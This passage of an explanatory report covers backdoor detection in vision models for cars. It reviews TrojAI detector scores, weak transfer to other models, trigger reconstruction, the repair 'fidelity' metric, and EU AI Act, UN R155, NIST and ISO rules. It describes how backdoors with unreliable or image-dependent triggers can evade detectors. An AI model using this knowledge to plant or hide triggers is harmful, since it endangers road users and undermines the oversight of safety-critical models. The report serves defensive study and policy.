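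| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.90, 0.61 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | Not listed |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | Not listed |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | Not listed |

These scores are good, but their practical value depends on how common backdoors are. A detector might catch 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones. If one in every 1,000 models in a public repository has a backdoor, that detector will flag about 100 clean models for each backdoored one it catches. A repository could hardly investigate them all. A carmaker choosing among five models could handle an occasional false alarm much more easily, perhaps by choosing another model.

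Detectors also did worse on models other than those they were built for. When the evaluators ran image-classification detectors on models from other rounds, one team's detectors did well on the third round and poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's later detectors transferred better. Reese and colleagues found many detectors robust to changes in network design and source dataset but extremely sensitive to training settings, model accuracy, trigger characteristics and noise, all of which a buyer may know little about.

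Some false alarms pointed to real weaknesses. Clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker might be able to exploit them much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. A buyer may have good reason to reject a model with one, even though nobody tampered with it.

One of the two main approaches, looking for unusual statistics in the weights, is fast but works best on small models and when the tester has other models for comparison. The other, reconstructing a trigger, was arguably the most successful approach, but it takes more computing and assumes a small, consistent trigger. This fits a yellow square better than Marksman's image-dependent patterns. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the programme explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent, so its scores can't be taken as detection rates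 for full-target backdoors.

Less reliable backdoors may also be harder to find, although the evidence comes from language models. In one round, four detectors each had an AUC of 1.00 on the original test models. On 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, their AUCs varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance. However, in an earlier question-answering round, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. The question matters for vision because many of AnywhereDoor's requests on MSCOCO succeeded only about half the time.

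TrojAI also tested repairs, using a score called fidelity that multiplies the share of the attack success rate removed by the share of clean accuracy kept:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after)/(ASR before) × (accuracy after)/(accuracy before).

The formula gives 0.87 for Marksman and 0.03 for Imperio when applied to Chow and colleagues' results for fine-tuning on TinyImageNet. It also gives a score near zero to a repair that destroys both the backdoor and the classifier. But fidelity only measures the triggers the tester knows about. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved.

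They recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test AI models before critical use, and combine screening with data checks, provenance records and monitoring. Their experiments also support using several detectors. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team, though the gains from combining were less consistent on held-out models.

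### What the EU AI Act requires

As of late 2026, none of the main European or international rules for vehicle perception requires a specific test for backdoors. The AI Act comes closest to naming the problem. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their weaknesses. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pre-trained components. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. It leaves the method for dealing with poisoning open, with no required detection rate or list of triggers to try.

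These duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in listed fields such as biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The later date covers products in Section A of the Act's Annex I, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

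Cars fall under Section B and need type approval, meaning that an authority must approve a car's design against safety and environmental rules before the manufacturer can sell it. Under the July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to Section B products, and Article 15 is not among them. Instead, the European Commission's *Article 109* amends the vehicle safety regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, to require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under that regulation for AI safety components. This provision has applied since 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

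The duty therefore falls first on the Commission, and a carmaker will face a poisoning requirement from this source only once the Commission adds one to the vehicle rules. The phrase "taking into account" also lets the Commission adapt Article 15 instead of copying it.

For high-risk systems that the Act covers directly, the amended text also requires a provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. A provider buying a vision model could use this requirement to ask for training records or access for backdoor tests. However, the requirement doesn't cover suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Many freely downloaded vision models would therefore be exempt, although downloads are one of the easiest ways for an attacker to deliver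 a backdoor.

Technical standards could eventually provide the missing test. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in Article 15 and aim to inform the standards and benchmarks that would put it into practice. European Parliament Research reports in *AI Act* (2025) that by 21 October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

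### Vehicle cybersecurity and voluntary guidance

UN Regulation 155 already applies to new cars in the EU. It requires a manufacturer to run a certified cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, manage risks from suppliers, monitor for attacks, and test whether its security measures work before the vehicle is approved. Its annex lists threats and countermeasures, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a test for backdoors in neural networks. A manufacturer that identifies model poisoning as a risk would have to address it and test the countermeasure. If the manufacturer overlooks the risk, it could pass its own tests without looking for a trigger, unless the approval authority objects.

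NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy, AI 100-2, defines the types of attack, including backdoor poisoning, and reviews defences and their limits. It doesn't require any test or process, but a manufacturer could use it to make sure that the risk assessment for Regulation 155 includes attacks on training data and models.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. It describes a process for managing data, developing and testing AI components, and building the safety argument for them. It mainly addresses dangerous behaviour caused by errors and limitations in the AI, and prescribes no backdoor test. Its data controls could make poisoning harder, but a manufacturer would still have to add a deliberate attacker to the analysis and search for triggers.
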